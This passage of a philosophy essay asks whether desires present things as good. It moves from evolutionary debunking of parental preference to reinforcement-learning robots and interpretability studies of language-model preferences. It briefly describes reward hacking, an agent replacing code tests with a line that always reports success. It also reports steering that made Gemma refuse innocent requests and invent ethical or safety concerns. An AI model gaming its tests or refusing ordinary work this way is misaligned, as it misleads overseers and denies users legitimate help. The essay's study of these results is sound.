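Someone who believes in independent values might say that selection favoured people who could recognise them. On this *tracking account*, our ancestors cared for their children because they grasped that they ought to, and grasping such truths helped them to reproduce. Street thinks it is simpler to say that caring for their children itself led parents to leave more descendants. Her explanation also covers why people tend to favour members of their own group, which many of us now think is unjustified. But if selection had nothing to do with the truth about value, it would be astonishing if it had led us to that truth, as it would be if a boat reached Bermuda steered only by wind and tides. Street finds it far-fetched that most of our values are mistaken, so she rejects independent values instead.

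The preference for one's own child is easier to debunk than values in general. When two children need the same help, each mother prefers that her own child get it. If their preferences are about which outcome is better, at most one of them is right. The same is true of every such pair, so at most half of these preferences are accurate, which is no better than chance. This argument doesn't require us to know which outcomes are better. Oddie can avoid the conclusion by saying that each preference is accurate from that mother's perspective, but then neither preference is evidence that one outcome is better than the other.

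The mothers' desires for their own children to do well are different, because they don't conflict. Both children's success may be good. Kin selection explains why each mother wants her own child to succeed so much more than she wants the other child to, but it doesn't show that either child's success isn't good.

A debunker can still say that selection would have made a mother want her daughter to succeed whether or not the daughter's success would be good, so the mother's desire is no evidence that it would be. But the mother has other evidence, because the girl and her teacher, who isn't related to her, also think it would be good for the girl to do well. Street would presumably reply that evolution influenced their attitudes too. That may be right, but the reply needs Street's general argument about human values, not just the one about a mother's care for her kin.

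### Can evolved desires still be accurate?

Reflection might correct what selection got wrong. Street replies that we can assess our values only by relying on other values, which evolution has also contaminated. This is a serious problem if we doubt all our values at once. But her own example of favouritism towards one's group suggests that reflection can sometimes succeed. If we have learned that this tendency is mistaken, we have corrected at least one evolved attitude. If we haven't, it is less clear that the tracking account fails to explain the tendency.

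Rossi and Tappolet, in *The Evolutionary Debunker Meets Sentimental Realism*, make a similar point. A debunker can't show that evolved evaluations are unreliable by listing some that we know are wrong, if she also says that we have no independent way of identifying the errors. They defend *sentimental realism*, on which values are independent of what we think or feel, but our concepts of them are tied to emotions. They take emotions, not desires, to be perceptions of value, so anyone who holds the appearance view of desire has to adapt their argument:

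1. What helps an individual to survive and reproduce usually contributes to its well-being too.
2. So the emotions that selection favoured, such as fear of snakes, are usually good for those who have them.
3. Things that really are pleasurable or joyful tend to be good for people, and things that really are fearsome or disgusting tend to be bad for them.
4. If emotions mostly perceived such values correctly, this would explain why the emotions that selection favoured are usually good for people.
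5. So those emotions are probably reliable more often than not.

The first step seems right about fear of snakes, but parental care doesn't fit it well. Under Hamilton's rule, selection can favour helping a child even when this reduces the parent's own chances of surviving and reproducing, and a mother who goes hungry to feed her children may be worse off herself. It would be more accurate to say that her care promotes her *children's* well-being. The argument might then support the claim that their success is good. But it would support the same claim about a stranger's children, so it doesn't support her preference for her own.

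The fourth step is weaker. If what helps us to survive is usually good for us, that explains why fear of snakes is good for us without assuming that the fear is an accurate perception of value. Rossi and Tappolet say that values have effects, which would give values a role in the explanation, but Street could fairly ask what the snake's being fearsome explains that its being venomous doesn't.

They also follow David Hume in thinking that people should take a "general point of view" to correct their emotions for biases due to distance in space or time. If this correction also applies to the distance between a mother and a stranger, she shouldn't trust her feelings about whether her child's relief would be better than the stranger's.

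Shaw's account of basic desires as an evolved skill at responding to reasons might help parents more, since one of its opening examples is the desire to hug a loved one. But the reasons in the account all concern a person's own interests, and a mother's main reason to relieve her daughter's pain isn't that doing so benefits the mother.

Adding that parents have reasons to care for their children, and that parental desires have the function of responding to those reasons, would not show that a mother's preference for her own child is accurate. Natural selection would equally favor a mother who cared for her own children and ignored everyone else's. Her desires would serve their biological function even if a stranger's pain was just as bad as her daughter's. To show that her preference was accurate, we would have to assume that she has *more* reason to help her own child, which is what Street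 asks us to explain.

Many mothers would say that they do have more reason to help their own children. Asked why her daughter should get the morphine, a mother is more likely to answer "because she's my daughter" than to claim that this would be the better outcome. If that is her reason, she can accept that kin selection undercuts the appearance of a better outcome and still give her daughter the dose. But Street says that selection also helped to produce the judgement that parents owe more to their own children, so that judgement needs some support besides seeming obvious to parents.

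## An agent trained by reward: does a value estimate present anything as good?

Engineers who build a robot that returns to its charging dock can know exactly how it came to do so, whereas people can only guess how natural selection shaped a mother's preferences. The engineers often use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives a number, its reward, that depends on what happens. Fox and Loewenstein (2025) describe two main families of methods in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?* In one, the program estimates how much reward to expect and chooses actions accordingly. In the other, it adjusts its *policy*, the rule that selects actions, without keeping such estimates.

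### Two robots in a corridor

Suppose two robots clean the same building. Each gets a reward of 1 for reaching its dock and no reward for anything else. A left turn at the end of the corridor leads to a doorway, and the dock is one step beyond it.

One of them, the forecasting robot, has a *value function*, which gives each place an estimate of the reward that will follow from there. Call the corridor s and the doorway s′. When the robot moves from one to the other, it compares its old estimate with what it has just found:

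error = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward for that step, and γ is a discount that makes later reward count for less. Suppose the estimates are 0.5 for the corridor and 1 for the doorway, γ is 0.9, and the step itself brings no reward. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.5, or 0.4. Because one trip might be unusual, the robot adds only a fraction of the error to its estimate for the corridor. This fraction is called the learning rate. If it is 0.1, the new estimate is 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 0.54.

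If every trip goes the same way, the estimate reaches about 0.76 after ten trips and gradually approaches 0.9. The correct value is 0.9, since a reward of 1 always comes one step after the doorway. The original estimate of 0.5 was too low.

The other machine, the habit robot, stores only a number θ, which sets its probability of turning left. When θ is 0, that probability is 0.5. Suppose the robot turns left and reaches the dock. A standard rule called REINFORCE then increases θ by the product of the learning rate (0.1), one minus the probability of turning left (0.5), and the discounted reward that followed (0.9). The increase is 0.045, which raises the probability of turning left to about 0.511.

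A probability of 0.511 isn't an estimate of anything. If somebody had moved the dock, it would be a bad policy, but it wouldn't be false, just as a knee-jerk reflex isn't false. The habit robot may be wrong about other things, such as whether it is in the corridor, but it needn't contain anything that could be wrong about what turning left will bring.

With enough practice, both robots will go straight to the dock. Fox and Loewenstein note that the two families of methods generally reach the same best policy, so we might not be able to tell from watching the robots which kind of method each one uses.

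They also think it is a mistake to call policy methods "value-free". The update to θ used 0.9 as an estimate of how much reward a left turn brings. The reward for the turn itself was zero, so the robot would never have learned to turn left from that alone. An estimate from one trip can also be inaccurate. If the storeroom is usually locked but happened to be open that day, 0.9 is much too high.

So training the habit robot does involve an estimate that can be inaccurate. But Fox and Loewenstein describe this estimate as "volatile", since the robot doesn't keep it for the next trip or consult it when choosing what to do. They would still count it as part of the agent, which they take to be the whole learning algorithm and not just the policy. This view seems right for an animal that keeps learning all its life. It is less natural if the engineers stop the training and copy the finished policy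 into a thousand new robots, which never make such estimates.

### What is the estimate wrong about?

The forecasting robot's 0.5 was too low as an estimate of reward. *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* describes Nicholas Shea's similar account of certain brain signals, in which one signal represents the reward to expect from a particular behaviour and an error signal indicates that this estimate is inaccurate. But the robot's estimate might also represent the corridor, or the docking it leads to, as *good*. What we could debunk by learning about the robot's training depends on whether it does.

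If the estimate represents only that reward will follow, then training is a good source for it, because the corrections moved it towards the reward that actually came. Learning that training produced the estimate therefore gives us a reason to trust it and does not debunk it.

The estimate is less reliable in unfamiliar places. *Reward Function Design* points out that training tends to make a value function approximate the true reward, but that the two differ in situations unlike those in training. If the owner moves the robot to a building where a similar corridor ends in a staircase, the estimate will be wrong. Someone who learns that the robot was trained elsewhere should therefore trust the estimate less.

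Suppose the estimate represents docking as good. Training would have produced a high estimate for any place where the engineers put the reward, including the bottom of the stairs. This makes the estimate suspect unless the rewards track what is good. Engineers who reward only good things are like the wise aunt, who plants desires mostly for what is good, while careless engineers are more like the demon.

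A value estimate can be accurate as a forecast of reward but inaccurate as an appearance of the good. *Reward Function Design* mentions a reward for writing computer code that passes a set of tests. An agent can get a high score by replacing the tests with a line that always reports success. If its value function gives the altered file a high estimate, the estimate correctly forecasts reward, but it is an illusion if it represents the file as good.

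This dilemma comes from combining the view that desires are appearances of the good with how the robot learns. Oddie, Stampe and Tenenbaum don't pose it, since they were writing about people, and it may not have been published in this form.

The value estimates of a robot this simple are better read as forecasts of reward than as appearances of the good. The robot compares its estimates with reward and never with goodness. If the engineers began to reward something worthless, it would adjust its estimates in the same way. We can explain everything it does without supposing that it represents anything as good. Milona and Schroeder's rule that normal perceptions should mostly be accurate also favours this reading, since trained estimates are usually right about reward.

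We could make the two readings agree by stipulating that, for the robot, being good just *is* bringing reward, but "good" would then be only a label for whatever brings reward, as in the trivial version of the old formula. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) describe a "reward hypothesis" that has shaped their field, on which we can think of every goal or purpose as the maximisation of a reward signal. They call it a dogma and think researchers should reconsider it. Even if it is right about goals, it doesn't follow that whatever brings reward is good.

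### From a forecast to an evaluation

A forecast of reward doesn't by itself make anything seem good. A meteorologist can forecast snow without snow seeming good to her. But the robot also goes where its estimates are high, and perhaps using a forecast this way makes it an evaluation.

In *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin considers what a state must do, besides being conscious, to be an experience that feels good or bad. He suggests that it must pick something out and motivate a response that amounts to taking a stance towards it, such as repeating an action, pursuing a situation or backing away from an object. He contrasts this with turning left at a junction merely because of past conditioning, which is almost exactly what the habit robot does.

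AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, looks like a better candidate. During play, when the program is no longer learning and gets no reward signals, its value network evaluates positions that might arise, and these evaluations affect which moves it is likely to make. Butlin contrasts AlphaGo with a deep Q-network, which gives each available action a score. He thinks those scores are more like feelings of motivation, because they come at the end of evaluating actions and don't feed into further thinking.

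These conditions don't settle whether such a state could be mistaken about what is good. Butlin deliberately leaves open whether a pleasant experience conveys that something is good or is more like the command "more of this!", which can't be inaccurate. AlphaGo's evaluations can be wrong about who will win, but that doesn't show that they present winning as good.

Some people would say that nothing can be good or bad for a machine, because it has no life to maintain. Butlin replies that animals have pleasant and unpleasant experiences connected with external events, such as reproduction, and that a non-living system could have the same internal processes. This is a reasonable defence of the idea that a machine could have such experiences, but it doesn't show that they would be accurate. If they represented things as good *for the machine*, and nothing was good for it, they would all be illusions.

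A machine can also be an agent without evaluating anything. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents because this kind of learning is sensitive to how useful their outputs are. He denies this of systems trained by supervised learning, which learn from examples of correct outputs. *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* adds that reinforcement learners that use a model of their environment to search ahead may be able to act for reasons. Both cleaning robots could be agents in the minimal sense, although only one forecasts reward.

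They may both have desires too, if desires are dispositions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, point out that on some dispositional theories even a simple reinforcement learner could have beliefs, provided it responded to changes around it in ways that promoted its goals. Many of these theories would also give it desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also discuss Heathwood's distinction between merely being disposed to get something and being *genuinely attracted* to it. They suggest that an agent might be genuinely attracted to an action when it reasons from its basic goals to that action, but not when it acts from rote habit. That would exclude the habit robot. But reasoning towards a goal seems closer to the rich set of dispositions of the man who carries spare batteries than to a radio's seeming good to him.

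### Schroeder on desire and reward

Timothy Schroeder, who raised the objection about rats, thinks that human desires depend on reward learning but don't represent anything as good. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states his theory, to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. The theory develops an idea of Fred Dretske's. Schroeder treats desire as a natural kind, which we identify by finding the brain structure that causes desire's familiar effects on action, pleasure and thought.

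In his chapter in Lauria and Deonna's volume, Schroeder describes how the brain produces an action. Suppose a woman walks into her office and sees a new book. Her brain prepares several possible movements, such as saying "book" or reaching for it. The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, hold all of these movements back by default. If getting a new book is a reward for her, her reward system sends a signal that helps to release the reaching movement. This system releases more dopamine when there is more reward than expected and less when there is less. The change in dopamine is much like the error that corrects the forecasting robot.

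Schroeder uses this account against several philosophers, including Oddie, Stampe and Tenenbaum, who trace all motivation to a perception, judgement or similar state. He has three main arguments:

- Parkinson's disease kills cells that carry the reward signal. Patients find it hard to start moving, but they don't change what they say about what they have reason to do.
- The taste of a mango or the colours of a painting can set off the reward system, although such perceptions don't seem to represent reasons or goodness.
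- Activity in the reward system normally causes pleasure, and judging that one has a reason to do something normally doesn't.

The first and third arguments work better against judgements than against appearances. A patient who can't get out of her chair may still long for a cup of tea, and tea may still seem good to her. Oddie would have to explain why this doesn't move her to act, but he needn't deny that she wants the tea. He could also say that the right connection between the taste of mango and the reward system makes mango seem good. Schroeder finds it more natural to say that the connection makes a person want mango for its own sake. The anatomy fits Schroeder's interpretation, but it doesn't clearly rule out Oddie's.

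If Schroeder is right, the forecasting robot's value estimate isn't a desire. It corresponds to the *expected* reward, while a desire determines what counts as a reward. The robot would want to dock only if it had a representation of docking that drove its learning. In many systems, the engineers' code checks whether the robot has docked and the robot receives only a number, so it isn't obvious that the robot meets this condition.

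The theory also has an odd consequence for machines that no longer learn. If wanting something is *using* a representation to drive learning, a robot would seem to lose its desires when engineers ended its training, even if it behaved as before. Schroeder might answer that the capacity to drive learning is enough, but engineers can remove that too. The Encyclopedia raises the opposite problem, that on this theory a creature by nature unable to move or feel could have desires if it could represent things and learn in the right way.

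### Railton on learning what to want

Peter Railton's chapter in the same volume is closer to the appearance view. His example is a lawyer who becomes a partner in a leading firm, as she had long hoped to, and finds that this isn't the life she wants. Railton thinks her desire itself can learn, whereas the usual explanation is that she wanted a satisfying life all along and had a false belief about how to get one.

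Railton thinks a desire has two parts. One is a favourable attitude towards something, and the other is the motivation this attitude produces, along with an expectation that the thing will be satisfying or beneficial. The attitude weakens when experience falls short of the expectation and strengthens when experience exceeds it. The forecasting robot's estimates rise and fall in much the same way. Like Gregory, Railton thinks a desire can have both directions of fit, but he assigns them to its two parts. The favourable attitude should be proportionate to the thing's actual value, while the motivation is directed at changing the world.

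Experiments on dogs support the claim that motivation isn't just an urge to supply something the body lacks. Experimenters kept dogs' stomachs full through a feeding tube, but the dogs still strongly wanted to eat when they saw food. Railton, following the neuroscientist Kent Berridge, argues that they wanted to eat because they *liked* eating. In addiction, wanting can separate from liking, and someone may crave a drug that no longer gives her any pleasure.

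Railton doesn't quite hold that desires aim at the good, since things can attract us in many ways we wouldn't call good. He also thinks that a degree of liking, like a degree of confidence, can't strictly be true or false, though it can be more or less fitting. But he allows that an evaluation can be out of proportion to a thing's value, which is close to what Oddie means by an inaccurate desire.

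On this account, a person learns from her experience of how things turn out, so she faces the robot's dilemma too. An outcome can be satisfying without being good. The dog that laps up antifreeze gets at least the sweetness it expected, so the taste will strengthen its liking before the poison takes effect. Railton thinks experience tends to correct misleading appearances over time, as when a glamorous watch turns out to be a disappointment. That seems right when the disappointment comes soon and is easy to trace to its cause. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* argues, relatedly, that even if Railton is right that sophisticated learning produces our moral intuitions, philosophers still have to give reasons for thinking those intuitions trustworthy.

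### Reward as evidence

de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, comes closest to the dilemma about the robot. In standard reinforcement learning, reward both corrects the agent's estimates and is what the agent tries to obtain. He thinks that in people and animals these two roles come apart. Our innate reward signals, such as those from high-calorie food, are only *evidence* about something he calls basic value, which our minds are trying to estimate. He compares them with the signals from the eye that help us judge how far away an object is. We use these signals to judge distance, but our judgement isn't about the signals.

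This allows a kind of debunking that the robot can't do. Suppose a vandal rigs a broom cupboard to send out a reward of 1. The forecasting robot's estimate for the spot outside it rises from 0 to 0.1, and the adjustment is sound because reward did follow. Telling the robot about the vandal would change nothing, because only more or less reward can alter its estimates. An agent of de Font-Reaulx's kind could dismiss the signal as misleading once it knew the source, as people do with an optical illusion. *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* likewise proposes that our brains treat reward signals as evidence about our own values.

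De Font-Reaulx points out that an agent that treats reward as evidence won't necessarily converge on the right estimates if its signals are systematically misleading, as when the target is healthy eating and the signal is sugar. Basic value also doesn't have to be real goodness, since he defines it by its role in controlling motivation. His example is Kurt, who pursues holiness although there may be no such thing. His theory therefore explains how an agent could discount a reward, but we would still need an account like Oddie's to explain what, if anything, would make the agent's estimates accurate.

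In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz argues that we can't fully identify an agent's values with its estimates of expected reward or with its representations of how rewarding particular outcomes are. If so, we couldn't learn what a machine values just by finding a value function inside it.

### Value networks in language models

A language model produces text by assigning probabilities to possible next words or parts of words, so in reinforcement learning the model is the policy. Developers may reward it when an automatic check shows that its answer is correct, or when another network, trained on people's choices between answers, predicts that people will like what it wrote. Only some training methods also use a value network.

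*Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO) normally uses a value network, which estimates at each point in an answer the reward the finished answer will get. If it estimates 0.6 and the answer earns 0.9, training makes the choices that followed more likely. *Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) replaces the value network's estimate with the average reward of several answers the model gives to the same question. If four answers earn 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average is 0.5, so training makes the two successful answers more likely and the other two less likely. That average is another volatile estimate, like the habit robot's.

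| Training method | What changes the model's probabilities | Value network during training? | Value network in the deployed model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning | Examples of text to imitate | No | No |
| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | Pairs of answers, one preferred to the other | No | No |
| REINFORCE and GRPO | Reward, often compared with an average | Usually not | No |
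| PPO | Reward compared with the value network's estimate | Yes | Usually not |

Developers usually leave the value network out of the finished product because the model doesn't need it to write text. Researchers have experimented with keeping it to guide a search through possible continuations, much as AlphaGo uses its value network to choose moves. In some versions of PPO, the value estimate is an extra output of the language model, so training that output also changes layers that the model uses for writing. Those changes can remain after developers remove the output.

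A deployed language model is therefore usually more like the habit robot than the forecasting robot, at least in the parts its developers designed. But its policy is an enormous network rather than a single number like the robot's, and that network may have learned to keep track of how well an answer is going. Butlin notes that an ordinary network in training doesn't register a reward while it processes an input, because the reward arrives afterwards and changes only its weights, the numbers that determine how it will process later inputs. He thinks this rules out one way for such a network to evaluate its input, but he sees no reason why a system must still be learning from reward to evaluate things. Researchers have to examine what a trained language model computes to find out whether it evaluates things, because knowing how it was trained isn't enough.

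## The preferences of a language model: evaluative seemings or dispositions

When researchers offer Gemma-3-27B, a language model from Google, two tasks and let it choose which one to do, it usually picks mathematics or fiction over requests for harmful material. So it has at least a disposition to choose some tasks rather than others. Whether anything seems good to it is harder to find out, but the cases about people suggest four tests:

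- Quinn's Radioman turns on radios that don't seem good to him. Does some state inside the model present one option as better than another, and does that state help to cause the choice?
- Scanlon wants a computer that he judges he has no reason to buy. Can the state inside the model conflict with what the model says is best?
- A man's longing for a worthless promotion is inaccurate because the promotion isn't good. Is there a standard that belongs to the model, and not just to the people judging it, by which its state could be mistaken?
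- Radiowoman should stop relying on her desire once she knows about the demon. Would a model give a preference less weight if it learned where the preference came from?

A model with only a rich dispositional profile, like that of the Radioman who carries batteries, could fail all four.

### Consistent choices

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between hypothetical outcomes and found that larger models had more coherent preferences. Their method gives each option a score, μ. In the version used by *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, a report on Gemma, the probability that the model chooses A over B is

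P(A over B) = Φ(μA − μB)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any difference between scores into a probability. If the scores are equal, the probability is 0.5, and if A's score is higher by 1, it is about 0.84. If A is one point above B, and B is one point above C, the model should pick A over C about 98% of the time. If it usually picked C, its preferences would be circular, like those of Gregory's conference traveller, and no set of scores would fit them.

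Finding scores that fit a model's choices doesn't show that anything seems good to the model. Scores would fit Radioman's choices very well, since he always goes for the radio. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, distinguishes scores that merely summarise an agent's choices from values that the agent represents and uses to choose. Consistent choices are evidence that such scores exist, but don't by themselves show that the agent represents values.

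The consistency also has limits. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) mentions a study by Mikaelson and colleagues in which models had some graded preferences about the future of AI systems, but these preferences were often incoherent.

Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, compared what three of Anthropic's Claude models said they liked with how the models behaved. They asked each model 300 times, in three wordings, what it would like to talk about. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 often named consciousness. Each model then explored a virtual building with four rooms full of letters. One room had letters on the model's favourite topics, and the other three had letters containing coding problems, repetitive chores and criticism of the model, respectively. In one version, the model could wander freely. In a second, it had 200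 coins, and the favourite room cost 20 to enter while the room of criticism cost 2. In a third, the rooms paid the model, and the room of criticism paid the most.

The models' choices generally matched what they had said they liked, though more closely for some models and conditions than for others. If the letters in a room seemed good to a model, we would expect it to pay to enter. But the Radioman also gave something up when he turned down a cheap holiday because the cottage had no radio, and Döring and Eker can explain his choice without supposing that anything appeared good to him.

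Tagliabue and Dung also tested whether models' reports about themselves stay the same when the prompt changes slightly. They gave four models a 42-item questionnaire on matters such as autonomy and purpose in life, then repeated it with additions that shouldn't matter, such as an instruction to put a flower emoji after every word. These additions generally changed the answers, though not at random. The questionnaire didn't ask the models to choose anything, so their preferences for rooms might be more stable. On Gemma, scores from repeated runs with the *same* wording correlated at 0.94. But *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) cites a warning from Khan and colleagues that the format of such tests substantially affects what they measure.

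### A direction inside the model

Researchers investigate how a model makes choices by examining its *activations*, the numbers it computes as it processes a text. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) distinguishes whether information about pain and pleasure is present in the activations from whether the model uses that information to choose. The same distinction applies to preferences.

Gilg and colleagues started from choices that Gemma and a larger model, Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-122B, made among 6,000 tasks. They scored each task as described above, then trained a *probe*, a weighted sum of the model's activations, to predict a task's score while the model was processing that task alone. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the scores at about 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen.

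A probe that merely detects mathematics will predict the choices of a model that likes mathematics. To test whether the probe tracked preferences rather than topics, the researchers kept the tasks the same and changed the preferences. They added prompts such as "you adore cheese" or "you hate cheese", and changes in the probe's output for tasks about cheese correlated closely with changes in the model's choices, at about 0.95. They also wrote ten-sentence biographies for the model to adopt and changed one sentence so that the character loved or hated some subject. On Gemma, in 36 of 40 comparisons, the probe's output changed more for the relevant task than for any of the other 49.

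In one test, the researchers had Gemma play Damien Kross, a character who enjoys cruelty. The probe's output was normally 4.52 points higher for harmless responses than for harmful ones, but when Gemma played Kross, it was 1.15 points higher for the harmful ones. The researchers also trained a second probe on a program that only encodes the content of a text, and that probe's output was still higher for the harmless responses. On Qwen, the first probe's gap shrank but didn't reverse.

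They then *steered* Gemma, meaning they changed its activations directly. They added the probe's direction while Gemma processed one task and subtracted it while Gemma processed the other. The probability that Gemma chose the first task ranged from about 0.01 to about 0.99, depending on the strength and sign of the change. Random directions of the same size had no effect.

So Gemma has a state that ranks options and can determine which one it chooses. There is weaker evidence that this state normally does so. Williams points out that removing the direction left Gemma's ordinary choices essentially unchanged, which suggests that the direction is at most part of the mechanism. Steering also had no comparable effect on Qwen.

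A signal that meant only "pick this one" might explain the steered choices just as well as a signal that meant "this one is good". But steering also affected Gemma when it had nothing to choose between. In the researchers' examples, Gemma refused innocent requests and invented safety concerns when steered one way, and called some work beneath it when steered the other way. When it was asked to rate its willingness out of 10, its answers ranged from 0 to 12. This looks more like a favourable or unfavourable view of the work than a pointer to one of two tasks. Still, a rich set of dispositions must also have some cause inside the model, and a single state could cause all of them without representing anything as good.

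### An attraction planted in the cache

Berg and Kaiser's experiment resembles Oddie's story about the demon. They had a model write short passages about its "present experience" in two meaningless places, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2. The passages were mildly positive and, on average, equally so for both places. Then the model processed the whole text again. During the passages about one zone, the researchers steered it along a direction they had derived from descriptions of states such as contentment and dread. They switched the steering off before asking the model which zone it would like to continue in.

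A language model stores results of its earlier processing in a cache and uses them as it continues. In this experiment the words were the same in every condition, and only the cache differed. Positive steering still made the model more likely to choose the steered zone, and stronger steering had a larger effect. The result was robust in five of the seven models tested.

We might say that the zone seemed good to the model, although nothing in the text made it better than the other one. But the effect was about as large when the passages described somebody else's visit. The steering also had about as large an effect on the model's predictions of what a person who had never been to either zone would choose. Berg and Kaiser conclude that the model represents something about the zone, not a record of how the model felt there. That fits the appearance view, on which the tea seems good to Nora,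 not her own state of mind. But the model may simply have come to believe that Zone K7 is a nice place, or even have acquired a tendency to write "Zone K7" whenever a question calls for one of the two names.

The researchers also compared versions of the language model OLMo-2-32B from different stages of training. The effect was nearly absent in the base model and still small after supervised fine-tuning. It emerged mainly during direct preference optimisation, which involves no value network. So a model can apparently acquire a link between such states and its choices without ever having anything like the forecasting robot's value function.

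Gemma was one of the two models without a robust effect, even though Gilg and colleagues could control its choices almost completely. The two teams derived their directions from different material, one from choices and the other from descriptions of feelings. Perhaps wanting something is separate from its feeling good in Gemma, as Railton thinks it can be in addiction. The difference in results might also come from the methods, since Gilg's team steered during the choice and Berg and Kaiser stopped steering before it.

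### When choices and judgements disagree

Recalcitrant desires, which conflict with what a person thinks best, are one of the best reasons to think that people's desires are appearances, so it would be useful to find one in a model. Disagreement between measures isn't enough to establish one, though it is easy to find. In a study by Ren and colleagues that Williams discusses, models rated how happy a conversation had made them and also said which of two conversations had made them happier. Across 42 models, the two measures had an average correlation of only 0.47. A woman who fills in a survey carelessly may also give answers that don't match, but this wouldn't show that she was torn between what she wants and what she thinks best.

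*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* reports earlier experiments on Gemma in which steering on the words of the tasks changed the probability of choosing a task by about 17%. When Gemma had to *rate* a task instead, steering on the task's words had no noticeable effect. The ratings changed only when the researchers steered at the start of Gemma's reply or during it. So it seems possible to change which tasks Gemma chooses without changing how it rates them. But the choices and ratings came from separate runs with different prompts, so Gemma never rated a task as bad and then chose it in the same run.

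Most of the evidence from Gilg and colleagues supports the opposite view. The stick still looks bent whatever anyone says about it, but the probe's output for cheese rose or fell when a prompt said that Gemma loved or hated cheese. This is more like Gregory's cinema example, in which hearing that the film was fantastic was enough to make him want to see it.

The researchers also gave Gemma prompts that set up conflicting preferences, such as a love of mathematics and a distaste for cheese, and then a mathematics problem about cheese. The probe's output tracked Gemma's overall preference. On Tenenbaum's theory, the problem should appear good from one perspective and bad from another before someone with both preferences reaches a verdict. The state the probe detects seems more like the verdict than like either appearance. Gemma may have separate states for the appeal of mathematics and the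 dullness of cheese, but this probe wouldn't reveal them because the researchers trained it to predict final choices.

In a better test, a model would first be asked whether a task is worth doing. If it answered no, but the internal state still favoured the task and sometimes led the model to choose it, the model would be in something like Scanlon's position with his computer advertisements.

### Mistakes by the model's own standard

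Kross's preference for harmful tasks isn't obviously mistaken by Gemma's standard, though most people would say it is mistaken. Gilg and colleagues define an evaluative representation as a representation of how favourable something is to the model *in its current context*. While Gemma is playing Kross, it favours harmful tasks, so a representation that gives them a high value is correct. But if a representation is correct whenever it matches what the current character favours, the account reduces to the trivial version of the old formula.

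Success gives us a clearer standard. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) found a direction in the activations of a small model, Qwen3-8B, that tracks whether the model is on course to achieve its goal. They derived it from conversations in which an assistant has to work out a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", by comparing activations from before and after the point in a paragraph where the assistant satisfied the rule. Activations along this direction were generally higher for correct code than for damaged code. Steering the model towards the low end made it go back and correct itself more often on mathematics problems.

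This state can apparently misrepresent what it tracks. Jiang and colleagues trained 50 copies of the model to pick a particular word, such as "accordion", from a short list. After the training, the favoured word had the highest value on this axis in about 36% of trials, up from 21%. They then asked some of these models to solve programming problems and to use the favoured word in their variable names. The models wrote fewer comments explaining their code, just as they did when the researchers steered them towards confidence. Calling a variable "accordion" doesn't help a program work, so if the word made the models more confident, they were overconfident by the standard that their confidence normally tracks.

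Like the cleaning robot's underestimate, though, that is a mistake about success, not about what is good. Jiang and colleagues also raised the value of one of the options in the user's message, and the model didn't choose that option any more often. They think the axis reflects the assistant's confidence in what it is doing, not how desirable the word is. Williams similarly argues that a direction Han and colleagues found in a model trained on a maze tracks how well the model is doing relative to its goals. A cool-headed chess player can track how the game is going without feeling much about it.

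Gilg and colleagues provide a more promising example. They wrote long documents in which a routine business request hid an ethical problem, such as a finance chief tipping off a friend about an unannounced acquisition. They also wrote a harmless version of each document. Without steering, Gemma raised no ethical problem about the harmless versions. When they steered it negatively on the harmless detail, it objected 49% of the time, compared with 2% when they steered it on a neutral passage elsewhere in the same document.

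Gemma's false statement that the document contained an ethical problem doesn't show that the steering produced an illusion. The steering may have made an innocent detail look bad, and Gemma may then have made up a problem to explain why. That would be an illusion by the standard Gemma applies to the same document without steering. But perhaps the steering only made Gemma disposed to object, and the false statement came afterwards. Similarly, a man who wakes up irritable may say something false about his breakfast, but his irritability isn't a false representation of it.

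### Wanting something, or playing someone who does

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini base their case for desires in AI on *language agents*, programs that combine a language model with a written memory and a procedure for making plans. In a simulated town called Smallville, each agent has a file that records its goals and experiences. One agent's file gave it the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited the other residents, asked them what they would like to do, and worked their suggestions into its plans. All these conversations would be hard to explain without mentioning the party. So on theories that identify desires with dispositions to act, or with whatever makes best sense of an agent's behaviour, the agent wanted to hold the party.

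*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends a similarly modest position, arguing that it is sometimes right to attribute beliefs and desires to language models because we can understand these states in ways that don't require a rich inner life. In the abstract for *The agency in language agents* on PhilPeople, Butlin remarks that it isn't obvious that language agents are agents at all, because they select their outputs by querying a language model. The party planner might then be only a character whose actions are chosen by asking the model what that character would do next.

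If the party planner has a desire, it is the kind that the Radioman with spare batteries has. A file that lists the party as a goal explains much of the agent's planning, whether or not the party seems good to the agent.

Williams describes a doubt that also applies to ordinary chatbots. On one account, training on human writing teaches a model to represent many characters to predict what they will say, and later training makes it adopt one of them, the helpful assistant, by default. An actor who plays Satan has to keep track of what attracts Satan, and this affects nearly everything he does on stage, although evil needn't attract the actor himself. Someone who could read the actor's brain might find a state that ranked options as Satan would, and might change his performance by altering that state. So a state can pass the test of ranking options and causing choices even if it is part of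 a performance.

The results for Gemma fit this account fairly well. Kross's preferences were slightly opposed to the ordinary assistant's, with a correlation of about −0.15. Yet a probe trained only on the assistant predicted Kross's preferences with a correlation of 0.24, so the two characters seem to share some internal mechanisms. The researchers found no clear sign of a single set of preferences underlying all the characters. Butlin, who worked on the study, thinks the state they found comes more from how the model represents characters than from reinforcement learning.

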